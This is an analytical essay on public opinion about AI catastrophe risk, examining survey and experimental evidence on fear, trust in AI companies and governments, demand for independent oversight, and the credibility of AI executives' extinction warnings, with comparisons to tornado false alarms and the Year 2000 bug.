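The general-feeling model can also explain some of the evidence for Siegrist's model. In the Zürich survey, the link between perceived risks and benefits shrank once the researchers controlled for trust, as it would if trust caused both. But the link would also shrink if trust were a sign of how much people like a technology, because controlling for trust would then remove part of the effect of liking.

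If Siegrist is right, a government could reduce fear of AI by creating a regulator that people respect. If a general feeling about AI drives both trust and fear, people who dislike AI will probably distrust the new regulator too and stay just as afraid. Which model is right may also change over time. By 2005 Britons had been arguing about genetically modified food for years, and most had a settled feeling about it. When a technology is new, trust in the people behind it could help form that feeling.

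Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research two decades after publishing his model and acknowledged that most studies were surveys, which provide limited evidence of causes. He called for experiments to test whether trust influences attitudes to a technology or results from them.

For AI, such an experiment would need a scandal unrelated to the technology. News that a company hid a failed safety test would lower trust but also give readers evidence that AI is dangerous, while news that the company cheated on its taxes would only lower trust. If people who read about the tax fraud then thought extinction was more likely than people who read about an honest company did, distrust would have increased their fear.

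### Fear and trust in the same Americans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between fear and several kinds of trust. Its data come from a survey of 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. It measures perceived risk by averaging agreement, on a seven-point scale, with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The others were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations.

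A correlation of 0 means that two sets of answers have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls by a fixed amount for each point the other rises. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one answer that could be predicted from the other. If the correlation arose entirely because fear causes distrust, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk (1.62 points in this survey) would lower trust in AI companies by 0.39 of a standard deviation. That is about 0.7 points, since the standard deviation of trust in AI companies was 1.83 points.

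| Kind of trust | Correlation with perceived risk | Shared variance | Implied fall in trust, in points on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | −0.39 | 15% | 0.71 |
| AI technologies | −0.43 | 18% | 0.70 |
| Governments, one question | −0.31 | 10% | 0.55 |
| Governments, three-question index | −0.12 | 1% | 0.19 |

A fall of 0.7 points is noticeable, but perceived risk accounted for at most a fifth of the differences in each kind of trust. The figure for companies may also be too high, because one of the three questions about them asked whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. A person who answers no is expressing fear as much as a lack of trust, so the two measures partly overlap.

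The two results for governments differ because the index combines the single question about trust with two questions about power, which ask whether governments can regulate AI development and enforce the rules effectively. The published correlations and standard deviations imply that the combined answers to the two power questions were almost unrelated to perceived risk. Americans who perceived more risk trusted governments less, but they were about as likely as others to think that governments had the power to act.

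It is unclear how much of this concerns extinction, because Bullock and colleagues report correlations only for the average of the four statements. Respondents agreed least with the statement about extinction, which averaged 3.86, compared with 5.07 for the one about harm to future generations. The survey data are public, so other researchers could calculate the correlation for extinction alone.

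### Why the same figures fit either direction

The points in the table depend on the assumption that fear causes distrust. The correlation between perceived risk and trust in AI companies is −0.39 whichever causes the other. If distrust causes fear, a fall of one standard deviation in trust would raise perceived risk by 0.39 × 1.62, or about 0.6 points. Nothing in the survey favours one calculation over the other, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causes with these data.

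Adding more variables doesn't show whether fear or distrust comes first. In the same survey, trust in AI companies correlated at 0.68 with trust in governments. Suppose the erosion view is right, and fear makes people distrust AI companies, which then leads them to distrust governments. The expected correlation between fear and trust in governments would be −0.39 × 0.68, or −0.27, which is close to the survey's −0.31. If distrust of governments instead leads people to distrust AI companies, and distrust of the companies makes them afraid of AI, the expected correlation is also −0.27.

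In both sequences, trust in companies comes between fear and trust in governments, and the survey supports that part. Among people who trusted AI companies equally, perceived risk would have a correlation of only about −0.07 with trust in governments. Among people who trusted governments equally, its correlation with trust in companies would still be about −0.26. In 2023, Americans' fear of AI seems to have had more to do with its makers than with governments, though the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated because of the overlapping question about control.

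Two other studies use the same kind of evidence but assume opposite causal directions, and neither could have detected whether its assumed direction was wrong. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, based on a Chinese household survey with 10,294 responses, examines how trust affects acceptance of AI by changing perceived benefits and risks. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* instead puts perceived risk before trust, but cautions that its one-off survey shows only associations.

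### Does trust in government carry over to AI?

Trust transfer is a narrower claim than the distrust-first view, because it concerns trust in AI rather than fear of it. *Beyond the machine* tests it with November 2024 surveys of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in Britain. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their trust in AI, government and university scientists, and their agreement with the statement "AI scares me".

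People who trusted their government more also trusted AI more. Each extra point of trust in government was associated with 0.14 points more trust in AI in Japan and 0.12 in Britain, after the researchers controlled for fear, confidence in using AI, trust in scientists and other people, and personal characteristics. Each extra point of fear was associated with 0.11 points less trust in AI in Japan and 0.23 in Britain. Fear was therefore about twice as strong a predictor as trust in government in Britain, but slightly weaker in Japan.

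The researchers added fear to their calculations after trust in government, which gives a rough test of the distrust-first view. If people who distrust the government trust AI less because their distrust has frightened them, the connection between the two kinds of trust should shrink sharply once the calculations include fear. In Britain it fell from 0.136 to 0.118, and in Japan from 0.147 to 0.142. Trust in government therefore seems to affect trust in AI mostly in ways that don't involve fear. However, the researchers measured fear with a single question about being scared, which is a crude measure and didn't mention extinction.

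Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found no sign of trust transfer in an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans, conducted in June 2018. People's confidence in companies, international bodies or the American government to develop or manage AI did not predict their support for developing it, although studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found such links. The survey measured support for developing AI rather than fear of it or trust in it, which may explain the difference from the later results. People may also have had little reason in 2018 to connect AI with particular institutions. The researchers had to explain to respondents that OpenAI was a non-profit research organisation.

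More recent work suggests that the effect depends on which institution people trust, and why. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed how 40,960 people in 24 countries answered a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They distinguish two ways trust could affect the answer. People may welcome AI because they expect competent institutions to govern it responsibly, or because they distrust the officials it could replace. For example, a shopkeeper tired of paying bribes to the local licensing office might prefer to deal with a machine.

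Their results are mixed, as one would expect if both things happen. Across two groups of ten countries, people who saw their institutions as competent and honest were more likely to think AI is good for humanity. But in a model that accounted for many other attitudes, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could predict an unfavourable view of AI. The survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any institution, so it cannot show which kind of reasoning they used.

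General optimism about science and technology predicted people's views of AI better than any kind of trust did, and it was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. This fits the general-feeling model, although the feeling is about technology as a whole. Flanders and Nungsari did not measure perceived risk or fear of extinction, and someone can think AI is good for humanity on balance while worrying that it might end in disaster.

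### Comparing countries

If distrust produces fear, countries whose people trust their governments should worry less about AI. Woods points to South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are far more excited about AI than Americans are. In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, at least half of respondents in each of these countries said they trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. But five countries chosen to illustrate an argument cannot establish a pattern. A proper test would use every country with data on both attitudes, including those where trust and fear are both high.

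The comparison between Japan and Britain partly supports this view. Japanese respondents trusted their government more than Britons did (an average of 3.36 against 2.85), which fits their greater trust in AI and lower fear of it. But Britons had more trust in university scientists and in other people, and within each country, people with more of either kind of trust tended to trust AI more. Based on those two kinds of trust, we would expect Britons to trust AI more than Japanese respondents did.

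In the World Values Survey data, a group of ten countries including Nigeria, Peru and Pakistan had relatively low confidence in the competence and honesty of institutions. It also had the smallest share of people who thought AI was good for humanity, at 57% of those who gave a view. The share was 61% in a group of mostly richer countries and 66% in a group of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. These groups also differ in wealth, religion and education, any of which could affect opinions of AI. Even a strong pattern across countries would not show that the people who distrust institutions within each country are the ones who fear AI.

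### What a panel survey would have to show

To support the distrust-first view, a panel survey would have to show that, among people who were equally afraid at the start, those who had less trust at that point became more afraid later. If fear and distrust rise in the same months but neither predicts later changes in the other, a general feeling about AI is a more likely explanation. A third round of questions would help researchers separate people who are always gloomy from those who have become gloomier.

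The survey would have to ask about extinction separately from other harms, and about AI companies, regulators and government separately. No published panel survey seems to have followed both fear of AI catastrophe and trust in institutions. Existing panels mostly concern people's experience of AI tools. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of an American state transport department before and after eight weeks with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found over three rounds that users' ratings of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and then levelled off. Both studies are about trust in AI itself.

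An election could help test whether distrust produces fear, because it changes trust in government for reasons that have little to do with AI. Democrats lost confidence in federal regulation of AI after the change of president in 2025, so if distrust produces fear, their fear should have risen compared with Republicans'. Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, but this fits the prediction only if the gap was smaller before the election. The new administration also introduced its own AI policies, so Democrats may have been reacting to those rather than to a general loss of trust.

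Research on other technologies shows that longer panels are possible. Connor and Siegrist followed people's views of gene technology over two years in *The stability of risk and benefit perceptions*. Pauer and colleagues cite a study of nuclear power that measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the 2011 Fukushima accident and found that it predicted how people responded to the risk afterward. Fear caused by the accident could not have produced distrust that existed before it, but an older dislike of nuclear power could have produced both the distrust and the later fear. Any researchers who measured trust in AI companies before the 2026 warnings about rogue agents could question the same people again to see whether that trust predicted their response to the warnings.

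## The view that fear raises demand for oversight

According to the oversight view, people who fear AI want someone other than its developers to control it, such as an independent evaluator, a public agency or an international body.

If a tenant learns that the boiler in her building could explode, she might stop taking the landlord's word that it is safe and ask the council to send an inspector. She may think the council is slow and badly run, but she wants the inspector anyway because, unlike the landlord, the inspector doesn't save money by skipping repairs. In a survey, she would report very little trust in the council but strong support for council boiler inspections.

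The view therefore combines two claims. The first is that fear raises demand for outside control of AI. The second is that fear moves trust from one body to another, meaning that frightened people become more willing to depend on whoever exercises that control. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### Relying on a regulator while checking it

Research on other hazards suggests that people can rely on a regulator and doubt it at the same time. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the dimensionality of trust in risk regulation*, examined attitudes to government regulation of five risks. For all five, people's answers varied along two independent dimensions. One was general trust, which covered competence, care, fairness and openness, and the other was scepticism about how officials make and carry out risk policies. A person can therefore score high on both. Poortinga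 and Pidgeon argued that in many situations a society may work better with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones.

Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*, called this combination critical trust. For example, a father has critical trust if he buys baby food because a regulator approved it, but also follows the recall notices and wants inspectors to visit the factory unannounced. A pollster who offered him only a scale from "a lot" of trust to "none at all" would learn little about his attitude to the regulator.

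*Critical trust* (Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2004) draws on a study that included 30 focus groups on two British safety regulators, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Railways Inspectorate. Participants thought of the two related bodies as separate and trusted them in very different ways. Some complained that HSE enforced petty rules, reacted too late and lacked money. When the researchers asked what HSE should do more of, the most popular answer was to give it more resources.

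EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) reports that the public trusted HSE because they saw it as independent of vested interests and willing to raise awareness of hazards, although they understood little about its core functions. An AI regulator might likewise win trust from people who could not follow its tests, if they believed it was independent of developers. But HSE had been inspecting workplaces for nearly three decades by then, and a new AI agency would have no such record.

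### Why more trust is not always better

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that increasing trust is the wrong aim. In *Onora O’Neill*, a Times Higher Education interview, she calls trustworthiness "what really matters". She argues that people should trust only the trustworthy. Those who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, would have been better off with less trust. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, she says that calling the task "rebuilding trust" gets things backwards, because institutions can make themselves more trustworthy but cannot produce other people's trust.

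If O'Neill is right, Americans' low trust in the leaders of AI companies is a problem only if those leaders deserve more. If an evaluator discovers that a developer hid a failed safety test, trust in the developer should fall, and a government that judged its AI policy by the level of public trust would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed. Some of the lost trust that proponents of the erosion view count as damage may therefore be people withdrawing trust that was misplaced.

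*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about the technology. In its example, a health insurer uses AI to predict its customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Independent agencies have certified the system, but a customer can still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer profits if the system overestimates her risk. Certification shows that a system meets certain standards, but it doesn't show whether the owner will use it in her interests. Many Americans fear the people using AI more than they fear autonomous agents, and independent testing of advanced AI would not remove that worry.

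Oversight can also fail to show who deserves trust. O'Neill complains of midwives who have to tick boxes instead of attending to difficult work, and of universities that keep anxiously watching their scores. According to the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, an audit gives people a reason to trust only if it can also reveal untrustworthiness, and much recent auditing has generated mistrust. An AI evaluator that only checked whether companies had filed the right documents would approve careful and reckless developers alike.

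### Support for independent standards

Polls show that people want someone other than developers to set the rules for AI. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Establishing guardrails for AI was very important to 74% and somewhat important to another 17%.

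Support this broad cannot come only from people who fear extinction. Even if all of the 73% who were concerned about human survival supported independent standards, another 13% of the sample must have supported them without saying they were concerned. That is about half of those who were unconcerned or gave no answer. Many people seem to want standards for AI for the same reasons they want them for lifts and medicines. Fear may still strengthen the demand. Bullock and colleagues linked higher perceived risk to more support for slowing AI.

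Quinnipiac's question did not specify who would set the standards. An independent body could be a public agency, a university laboratory or a private auditor, so respondents could support the idea without accepting government control. The government was an explicit option in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an advocacy group's online poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10–11 June. In that poll, 62% chose government-led safety standards and 24% chose company-led ones. Asked about reviews of advanced models before release, 65% wanted a compulsory government review and 22% a voluntary one, so an arrangement like the voluntary accord of September 2026 would have satisfied only a minority.

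The AI Policy Institute's questions sometimes led respondents towards an answer. For example, 84% of respondents agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, but they had no way to agree with only one half of it. The comparison between government and companies is more useful because it presented an argument for each side.

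The results by party suggest why people who distrust a government might still want it to regulate. In the poll, 94% of Democrats disapproved of President Trump. When asked only whether they supported government safety testing of AI models, 56% of Democrats said yes, compared with 65% of Republicans. When the alternative was letting companies set their own standards, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose the government. The poll included only about 350 voters from each party, so the second gap could easily be chance, and the questions also differed in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if Democrats disliked the federal government under Trump and disliked companies policing themselves even more.

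### An experiment on who should regulate

Asking people to choose between whole proposals gives a better idea of what matters to them. Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between two proposed regulations nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

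The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms), and where they would apply (nationally or internationally). The researchers combined these features at random, a method called a conjoint experiment, and calculated how often people chose proposals with each feature, averaging over the other two. If a feature made no difference, people would choose proposals that had it 50% of the time.

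| Choice | Overall preference | Gap, in percentage points | Countries that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Safety | 12 | China (no statistically clear preference) |
| Government or technology firms | Government | About 3 | Brazil (slightly preferred firms); India and South Africa (no clear preference) |
| International or national | International | About 3 | China (preferred national); United States (no clear preference) |

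A 12-point gap means people chose safety-focused proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-focused ones about 44% of the time. The preference for government over firms was only a quarter as large, and it disappeared for AI in the workplace. People seem to care much more about the purpose of regulation than about who writes it.

Perceived risk followed the same pattern. Before the experiment, participants rated whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society. Those who saw it as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less over who should regulate and at what level. This supports the claim that frightened people want stricter control, but gives little sign that fear makes them turn from companies to governments. Some other trait of the worried participants could also explain their preference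 for safety. The question covered every kind of risk, and most participants were probably not thinking about extinction.

The study may have missed some support for outside oversight because its German participants could choose government authorities or technology firms, but not a university laboratory or an agency independent of both. Those who wanted independent scientists in charge had to pick the option they disliked less.

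Participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Even proposals from technology firms scored above the midpoint on average, so participants did not reject self-regulation outright. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar among those who passed.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about trust in government and technology firms. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. People with more trust in their government were not more likely to agree, and neither trust nor distrust of technology firms made a significant difference. But when participants had to choose between government and firms, those who trusted the government preferred it more strongly. Even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government authority. Trust in government may therefore have little to do with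 whether people want AI regulated, but some influence on who they want to regulate it. The analyses of trust were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to them in advance.

### Which bodies people would trust

Few surveys ask people to compare a full list of possible overseers. The Americans Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 had the most confidence in the military and university researchers to develop AI, which is a different job from overseeing it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found general support for regulating AI, but only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. Trust in governments was often not high either.

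*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) recommends building trust in AI through bodies that people already trust, including universities, professional associations and independent regulators. This would be easier than getting people to trust a new agency. But a university that certified AI models would need access to companies' systems and perhaps their money, and people who now trust its independence might stop trusting it.

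People can also trust AI more than they trust the institutions around it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, has held online discussions and surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, while about 34% trusted AI companies, and that 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives.

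Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes one round with 1,052 participants in which 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% said the same of elected officials. These look like answers to two separate questions. If so, the share who trusted their chatbot but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, reaching 58% only if nobody trusted both. The gap in trust between chatbots and companies is also uncertain, because Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that participants were asked whether chatbots act in their best interests, but whether companies "do what is right". People who join an online discussion run with the help of AI may also be unusually comfortable with the technology.

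Even so, a 30-point gap between chatbots and officials is too large to dismiss, and it could help or hurt the case for oversight. People who like their chatbot but distrust its maker have good reason to want oversight, because they could then keep using it. But those who think machines are fairer than politicians may see little point in having politicians oversee AI. In Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives, though CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that only 3.7% would let AI make the actual choice.

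When participants in the same research judged which institutions serve their interests, they ranked chatbots above faith leaders and civil servants, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. Public research institutions could plausibly evaluate advanced AI, so their high ranking supports the idea that people would accept some outside overseers more readily than others. But participants weren't asked who should prevent a catastrophe.

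### Asking for rules from a government people doubt

The main objection to the oversight view is that people ask for regulation from a government they do not expect to deliver it. In a poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Majorities of Democrats and independents took this view, while Republicans were divided. AP-NORC's September poll similarly found that more people wanted the government to keep AI under control than believed either party could handle it well.

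If the CBS and Quinnipiac figures held for the same population, at least 53% of Americans (86 + 67 − 100) would both want independent safety standards and doubt that government policy will keep AI use appropriate. The true minimum may be somewhat different because the polls were four months apart and the warnings about rogue agents came in between, but the overlap is almost certainly large.

People can consistently hold both opinions, because one is about what should happen and the other is about what they expect to happen. The tenant with the dangerous boiler wants the council to inspect it because the danger is serious, even if the council has a poor record.

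The combination weakens the claim that fear moves trust to regulators, because most Americans do not expect the government to succeed. They may be asking it to earn their trust, or turning to it because nobody else can compel a company to do anything. Either would count as demand for oversight without showing that trust had moved from developers to the government.

Critical trust partly answers the objection. Someone who doubts that current policy will work may still be willing to rely on a properly funded agency that publishes its findings. Existing polls can't distinguish that person from someone who would trust no agency. Pollsters could learn more by describing a specific regulator, including its powers, funding and independence from politicians, and asking people whether they would accept its judgment that a model was safe. They could then ask how closely people thought others should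 watch the regulator.

### Whether unmet demand would lower trust in government

If fear makes people demand rules and no rules follow, the oversight view could predict the same result as the erosion view. People would first turn to the government for protection and later blame it for not providing it. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that policies far from what citizens want risk undermining confidence in regulatory institutions. But they measured people's preferences and did not track what happened when governments acted against them.

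The closest evidence concerns whether people feel heard. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2024 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 69% of people who felt they had a say in what government does reported high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had no say. But the survey was not about AI, and trust could come first, since people who already trust the government are more likely to believe it listens to them. Having a demand for one kind of regulation ignored is also a much smaller grievance than having no say at all.

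An experiment could test whether people lose trust in government when it fails to provide the oversight they want. Researchers could tell one group that lawmakers had passed an AI safety bill, tell a second that lawmakers had rejected it, and tell a third nothing about it. If so, the second group should trust government less than the third, and the gap should be widest among people who had said beforehand that they wanted such a bill. If people who opposed the bill lost just as much trust, the cause would be something else, such as a general dislike of political fights.

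How much trust the government loses by failing to act also depends on what people expected. Those who never thought it would act have little reason to think worse of it. Any further loss would be more likely among the minority of Americans who still expected government policy to work when CBS News asked them in May.

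## Whether warnings from AI companies cost them credibility

AI companies warn that the technology they build could kill everyone. Listeners might believe a company more readily than a campaigner, because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interests. Or they might decide that the company profits from looking dangerous, and trust it less. A company that issues warnings could also lose credibility later if the catastrophe never comes.

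### Speaking against one's own interest

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students judge a speaker who argued for putting environmental protection ahead of business. Some students had learned beforehand that he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, so they expected him to argue the opposite. These students thought him less biased, and his speech changed their opinions more.

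The study separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. His background may have slanted his view of the facts, or he may know the facts but tell his audience what it wants to hear. People could suspect an AI executive of both. He may have spent his career among people who expect AI to transform everything, and so honestly overrate its power to do harm. People could also suspect him of adjusting his warnings to suit investors or consumers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that talk of danger helps with fundraising because it reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, but that it also frightens consumers.

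Warnings from AI companies also become less surprising with repetition. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the heads of other AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Few people had heard a company talk about its own product that way, but by 2026 they had heard it many times. A listener who expects AI executives to predict disaster has no reason to think them unusually honest when they do.

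A convincing warning may not make people trust the person who gives it. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal could be highly persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power. People still would not have trusted him to run the courts. Likewise, a distrusted executive could convince people that AI is dangerous without making them more willing to depend on him.

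Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced AI, calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Between 23 March and 3 April, it asked people to say in their own words whether they trusted him on the issue. Many respondents were receptive to his warnings, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Musk is not representative of other AI executives, though, because many Americans distrust him over politics.

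### The charge that the warnings are marketing

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom from AI and people who predict abundance are both promoting the idea that the technology is immensely powerful. If a company says its system might outwit the human race, a customer can assume it will handle routine work such as invoicing. Critics add that the companies gain politically, because they can ask for licences and tests that small rivals can't afford, and can keep legislators busy with a future disaster while AI already in use leads to job losses and wrongful arrests.

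Gizmodo described the executives' warnings as both a sales tactic and an earnest prediction, and noted that the executives had all but begged Congress for regulation while selling AI to the government. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* argued that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Price quotes and criticizes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editorial's argument seems to contradict the claim that companies use fear to get regulation, but both could be true if the companies want rules for hypothetical future systems and no liability for what their present ones do.

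David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canada's parliament that the idea that these warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because researchers had raised the same concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought they were mostly desperate, because they were a few years from building something that scared them and wanted somebody to defuse the race (openparliament.ca).

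The concern is too old for AI companies to have invented it, but an executive could still use an old and sincere argument as a sales pitch. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has often dismissed predictions of doom, which suggests that they don't benefit everyone in the industry. They could still benefit the companies that make them, by persuading people that only two or three companies can be trusted to build AI. Nvidia gains nothing from that belief, because it sells chips to anyone who wants to build AI.

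The If Anyone Builds It website accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* says that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. That is correct, and someone who can assess the technology should ignore the motives. Most people can't assess it, so for them the speaker's motives matter a great deal.

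Price observes that people with something to lose often attack the motives of those who warn of a danger. He argues that decision-makers should disregard such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. This rule is a strong defence for independent experts who warn about AI, such as university scientists, but it protects company executives less well because a company's financial interest does bear on its credibility.

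What people give up to issue a warning is better evidence of their sincerity than the words they use. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. An executive who gives the same warning and stays in the job gives up very little.

### What Americans think the motive is

In Public First's September survey for Politico, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, The Express Tribune reports. The rest chose neither explanation.

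The result is evidence against the simplest version of the marketing prediction, that people who hear the warnings will conclude they are a trick. Landymore calls the doubters "a loud minority". But the poll came within days of a call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower AI development, which would cost their companies more than another warning would. The poll might have found more suspicion in a quieter month. It also made people choose between saying that executives believe the warnings and saying that the warnings are marketing, although an executive can believe a warning and also know that it helps sales.

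Believing that AI leaders are sincere is only part of trusting them. In the Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI leaders. If both results held for the same population, at least about a quarter of Americans (50 + 74 − 100 = 24%) thought the leaders meant their warnings but still distrusted them.

These people may even judge an executive who believes his own warnings more harshly than one who exaggerates to attract investors, because the sincere executive is reckless while the other may be harmless. According to Landymore, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. His complaint would have been weaker if he had thought they were exaggerating.

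According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI company may use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger who heard that would probably believe the warning, but would also wonder why Boeing was still building the aircraft.

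Some people may believe the warnings are marketing because they already doubt the danger. In the Politico poll, 22% saw a very small risk or none, and 26% suspected marketing. If these are mostly the same people, many may have first found extinction absurd and then looked for a reason why anyone would predict it. The published reports do not give the overlap or show whether people who think the warnings are sincere trust the companies more.

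No published experiment seems to have tested how trust in AI companies depends on who gives an extinction warning (for example, an AI executive, an executive who has just resigned or a university scientist), so commentators have had to guess from trends. In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, Tangermann (2026) blames "fearmongering" and out-of-touch remarks for alienating the public, and cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

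Pew's results for the years in between make that explanation less convincing. The share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% by August 2023. Executives first signed a public extinction warning in the spring of 2023, which fits the timing, but millions of people had also tried ChatGPT for the first time the previous winter. The share has barely changed since August 2023, despite three more years of warnings. The warnings may still have changed what people think of the companies, which Pew did not ask about.

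### When the tornado does not come

People who issue warnings can also lose credibility by being wrong. Tornado warnings are among the best cases for studying this, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false alarms. Researchers measure the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. More people died in places with a higher false-alarm ratio, after the researchers accounted for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The most likely reason is that residents who had experienced many false alarms were slower to take shelter, although the casualty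 records contain no information about what residents were thinking.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found that people in counties with more false tornado alarms were no less likely to say they took protective action. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where about three in four tornado warnings were false alarms, as in the rest of the country. Residents underestimated the share of false alarms, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual share in their county.

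These results may conflict because one study counted casualties and the other asked people what they do, which they may describe too favorably. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Joseph Ripberger and colleagues came closer to measuring trust. In their regional survey, people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a warning. So false alarms can damage trust, but mainly among people who notice them. Forecasters have kept a good deal of trust even though they are wrong three times out of four.

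A family that takes shelter because of a false tornado alarm loses only half an hour. An AI company that warns of extinction is describing a danger that might justify stopping a whole industry. If people came to believe that they had given up better medicines or a pay rise for nothing, they would probably be less forgiving than they are of a false tornado alarm.

Admitting uncertainty seems to help. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions. But they could learn what a 30% chance of frost meant by seeing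 many nights of forecasts and results, whereas nobody can learn from experience what a 10% chance of extinction means.

### The Year 2000 bug

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900, disrupting banks, power stations and hospitals. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong that day, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated or invented work for themselves.

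The faults were real. In Sheffield, engineers failed to correct a program, which then miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Without the repairs to other programs, there would have been many more such errors.

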